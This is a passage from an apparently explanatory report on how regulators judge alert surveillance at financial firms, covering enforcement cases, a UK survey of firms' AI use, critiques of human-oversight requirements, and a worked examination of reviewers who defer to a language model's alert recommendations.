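The closest case to automatic closure of communications alerts involves CFSB, a much smaller US bank. According to Willkie (2026), the OCC found that the bank's alert software had "auto-closed a very high percentage" of alerts, including some that the bank should have escalated. The OCC's order required the bank to appoint a committee to oversee compliance. The finding doesn't make automatic closure unlawful. A high closure rate is normal when most alerts are false, but a person should have reviewed some of the alerts that CFSB's software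 closed. An examiner reviewing similar software should ask for the firm's samples of closed alerts before asking about the closure rate.

In two other cases, one firm left known problems unfixed and the other had too few compliance staff. FinCEN fined a US broker-dealer $125 million, a record for such a firm under the Bank Secrecy Act. Troutman reports that the firm had not fixed monitoring faults identified in a 2018 order, and so left more than 50,000 foreign currency transfers, worth over $10 billion, unmonitored. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* reports that regulators linked a large backlog of alerts at Shinhan to a "chronically" understaffed compliance team.

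A broker-dealer remains responsible for its alerts when an affiliate runs them. Merrill Lynch delegated most of its anti-money-laundering work to its parent, Bank of America, whose software grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that the SEC fined Merrill $7.5 million over missed suspicious activity reports. Merrill settled without admitting or denying the findings.

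Failing to connect alerts can be as harmful as failing to read them. In October 2026 FINRA published an $800,000 settlement with a broker-dealer that had helped sell dozens of small share offerings, many of which then showed signs of market manipulation. Lowenstein Sandler describes supposedly unrelated customers who gave the same home address, reported six-figure incomes but no job, and traded in identical patterns. A reviewer looking at only one of these accounts might see nothing wrong. The broker-dealer had to hire an outside consultant, and it had already settled with FINRA in 2017 over similar weaknesses.

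In all these cases, regulators could prove a failure from counts, dates and settings, without showing that a particular analyst should have understood a particular alert. An examiner of communications surveillance can start the same way, by comparing how many alerts the system raised with how many a person read, and asking who decided to leave the rest unread.

### How UK firms say they oversee AI

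Surveys show what controls firms have, but not how well those controls work. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the Bank ran with the FCA and published on October 26. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 86% of the 196 respondents used AI. Most of the detailed results come from the 105 that answered the full survey. Of those, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

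On these figures, people remain formally in charge of most of what AI agents do in the firms surveyed. This makes the quality of their oversight more important, and the survey gives some reason for concern. Firms were more likely to control data risks before deploying a system than to monitor and review it afterwards. For highly material systems from outside suppliers, 81% of firms relied on vendors' assurances and contracts. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA's examples of poor practice include accepting vendors' assurances without testing them. Some of the 81% may also have run their own tests, so the figure doesn't show how many firms relied on untested assurances.

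The survey results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, and both the respondents and the questions have changed since the 2024 survey. Large firms also dominate some of the figures. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. A small broker-dealer therefore cannot use the survey to show that its arrangements are normal. Even a representative figure would be weak evidence that a practice is adequate, since a common practice can still miss most misconduct.

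### Can a human check make matters worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies. Some banned decisions made solely by software, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input.

Green's argument starts from evidence that people often defer to an algorithm's bad recommendations and, when they do overrule it, frequently make the decision worse. A policy that requires human oversight therefore can't provide the protection it is meant to. It also makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt, because an agency can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, although others chose the software and set the working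 conditions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the plan. A surveillance team could apply the evidence requirement directly by testing how its reviewers perform with the software's recommendations before relying on their review.

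*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists several roles for people in such systems besides correcting errors, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected and providing someone to hold accountable. These roles are reasons to give a broker who faces dismissal a hearing with a person, however accurate the software is, and to have a principal sign off on communications, which identifies who must answer for a bad one.

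The cases support parts of both positions. At Bank of America, no analyst could have corrected a threshold by reading alerts more carefully, so Green is right that the design of the system matters more than the presence of people in it. But CFSB's failure counts against using Green's argument to remove reviewers, because the software closed alerts that a person needed to review. Both cases fit Green's conclusion that agencies should prove their oversight works.

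These cases give less support to the fear that reviewers take the blame. Regulators penalized Bank of America, CFSB, LPL and MetLife's firms, not the analysts who read their alerts. But fines on a company don't show what happens to its staff, and a firm may quietly dismiss an analyst for missing an alert when its own targets allowed only 30 seconds to read it. An examiner should ask how the firm responds to missed alerts. If it always retrains the reviewer and never changes the software or the workload, it is using the reviewer in roughly the way Green describes.

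The need for accountability and appeal is a strong argument for human review of disciplinary decisions, as the Uber drivers' case shows, but it doesn't extend to first-level review of alerts. An appeal helps only someone who knows about a decision and has a reason to challenge it. A trader whose leak the firm overlooked has no reason to appeal, and the investors who lost money never learn that an alert existed. Nothing replaces testing whether the firm closes the right alerts. A firm that cites accountability as its reason for having people read every alert should say who would hold the reviewer to account and how they would find out about a mistake.

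### A worked examination

Suppose an examiner visits an invented broker-dealer where a language model recommends closing or escalating each alert and two reviewers make every decision. The firm's procedures require them to read the whole conversation. Its compliance head says that a person decides every alert within a day. For September, the firm provides these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
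| Alerts | 12,000, with no backlog |
| Average time per alert | 40 seconds, or 133 hours in total |
| Reviewers' available time | 300 hours, or 90 seconds per alert |
| Model recommended closing | 11,700; reviewers overruled it on 12 (0.1%) |
| Model recommended escalating | 300; reviewers overruled it on 60 (20%) |
| Seeded relevant messages | 35 of 50 escalated (70%) |
| Closed alerts that investigators re-read | 300, of which 2 were relevant |

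The 0.1% override rate proves little by itself. However, the difference between 0.1% and 20% suggests that the reviewers look more closely at a recommendation that would create work for someone, so the examiner asks for the seeded results in more detail.

The model had recommended escalating 30 of the 50 seeded messages, and the reviewers escalated 29 of those. It had wrongly recommended closing the other 20, and the reviewers escalated only 6 of them, or 30%. With so few messages, the true rate could be between about 15% and 52%, but even the top of that range is poor. The 70% average obscured this because the model was right on most of the test messages.

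Either the reviewers cannot recognise this kind of misconduct, or they can but the recommendation misleads them. To find out which, the examiner asks the firm to give the reviewers 20 similar messages without a recommendation, and they escalate 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between reviews with and without a recommendation about 1% of the time, so the reviewers appear able to recognise the misconduct, and the recommendation is probably misleading them.

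Next the examiner looks at how long reviewers spent on each alert. They closed 4,000 alerts in under ten seconds each. Of these, 3,100 were copies of newsletters, which it is reasonable to close that quickly. The other 900 were conversations of more than 500 words, and a typical adult reads about 40 words in ten seconds. The firm has no record that anyone had read these conversations under an earlier alert, and unless someone had, the reviewers did not review them in any useful sense.

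The 12 overrides are more encouraging. Investigators took up every one, and the reviewers, who had access to trading records, say that nobody discouraged them from escalating. The firm therefore does reasonably well on competence, information and authority. It also gave the reviewers more time than they used, although 90 seconds would be too short for a difficult alert. It fails on effect, because human review adds little when the model wrongly recommends closing an alert.

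The two relevant alerts in the re-read sample fit this view. Reviewers closed 11,748 alerts in September, and at the sample's rate of two in 300, they would have missed about 78. The plausible range is roughly 10 to 280, too wide for the examiner to include an estimate in the findings. But reviewers did miss the two alerts in the sample, and the firm should investigate both immediately.

The examiner concludes that the review is adequate for newsletters but nominal for many of the conversations that the model recommends closing. The 900 conversations best support a formal finding, because the firm broke its own procedures and FINRA does not count merely opening a message as review. The override rate alone would not be enough to support a finding.

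The firm offers to hire a third reviewer, but that would probably achieve little because the current two used less than half of their available time. The examiner instead asks the firm to reread the 900 conversations, find out why the model misjudged the 20 seeded messages, and, for alerts about confidential deals and customers' money, hide the model's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a first decision. The firm should then repeat the seeded test with at least 100 messages that the model misjudges. If reviewers still escalate only about 30% of them, the firm can no longer count their agreement with the model as a separate safeguard.
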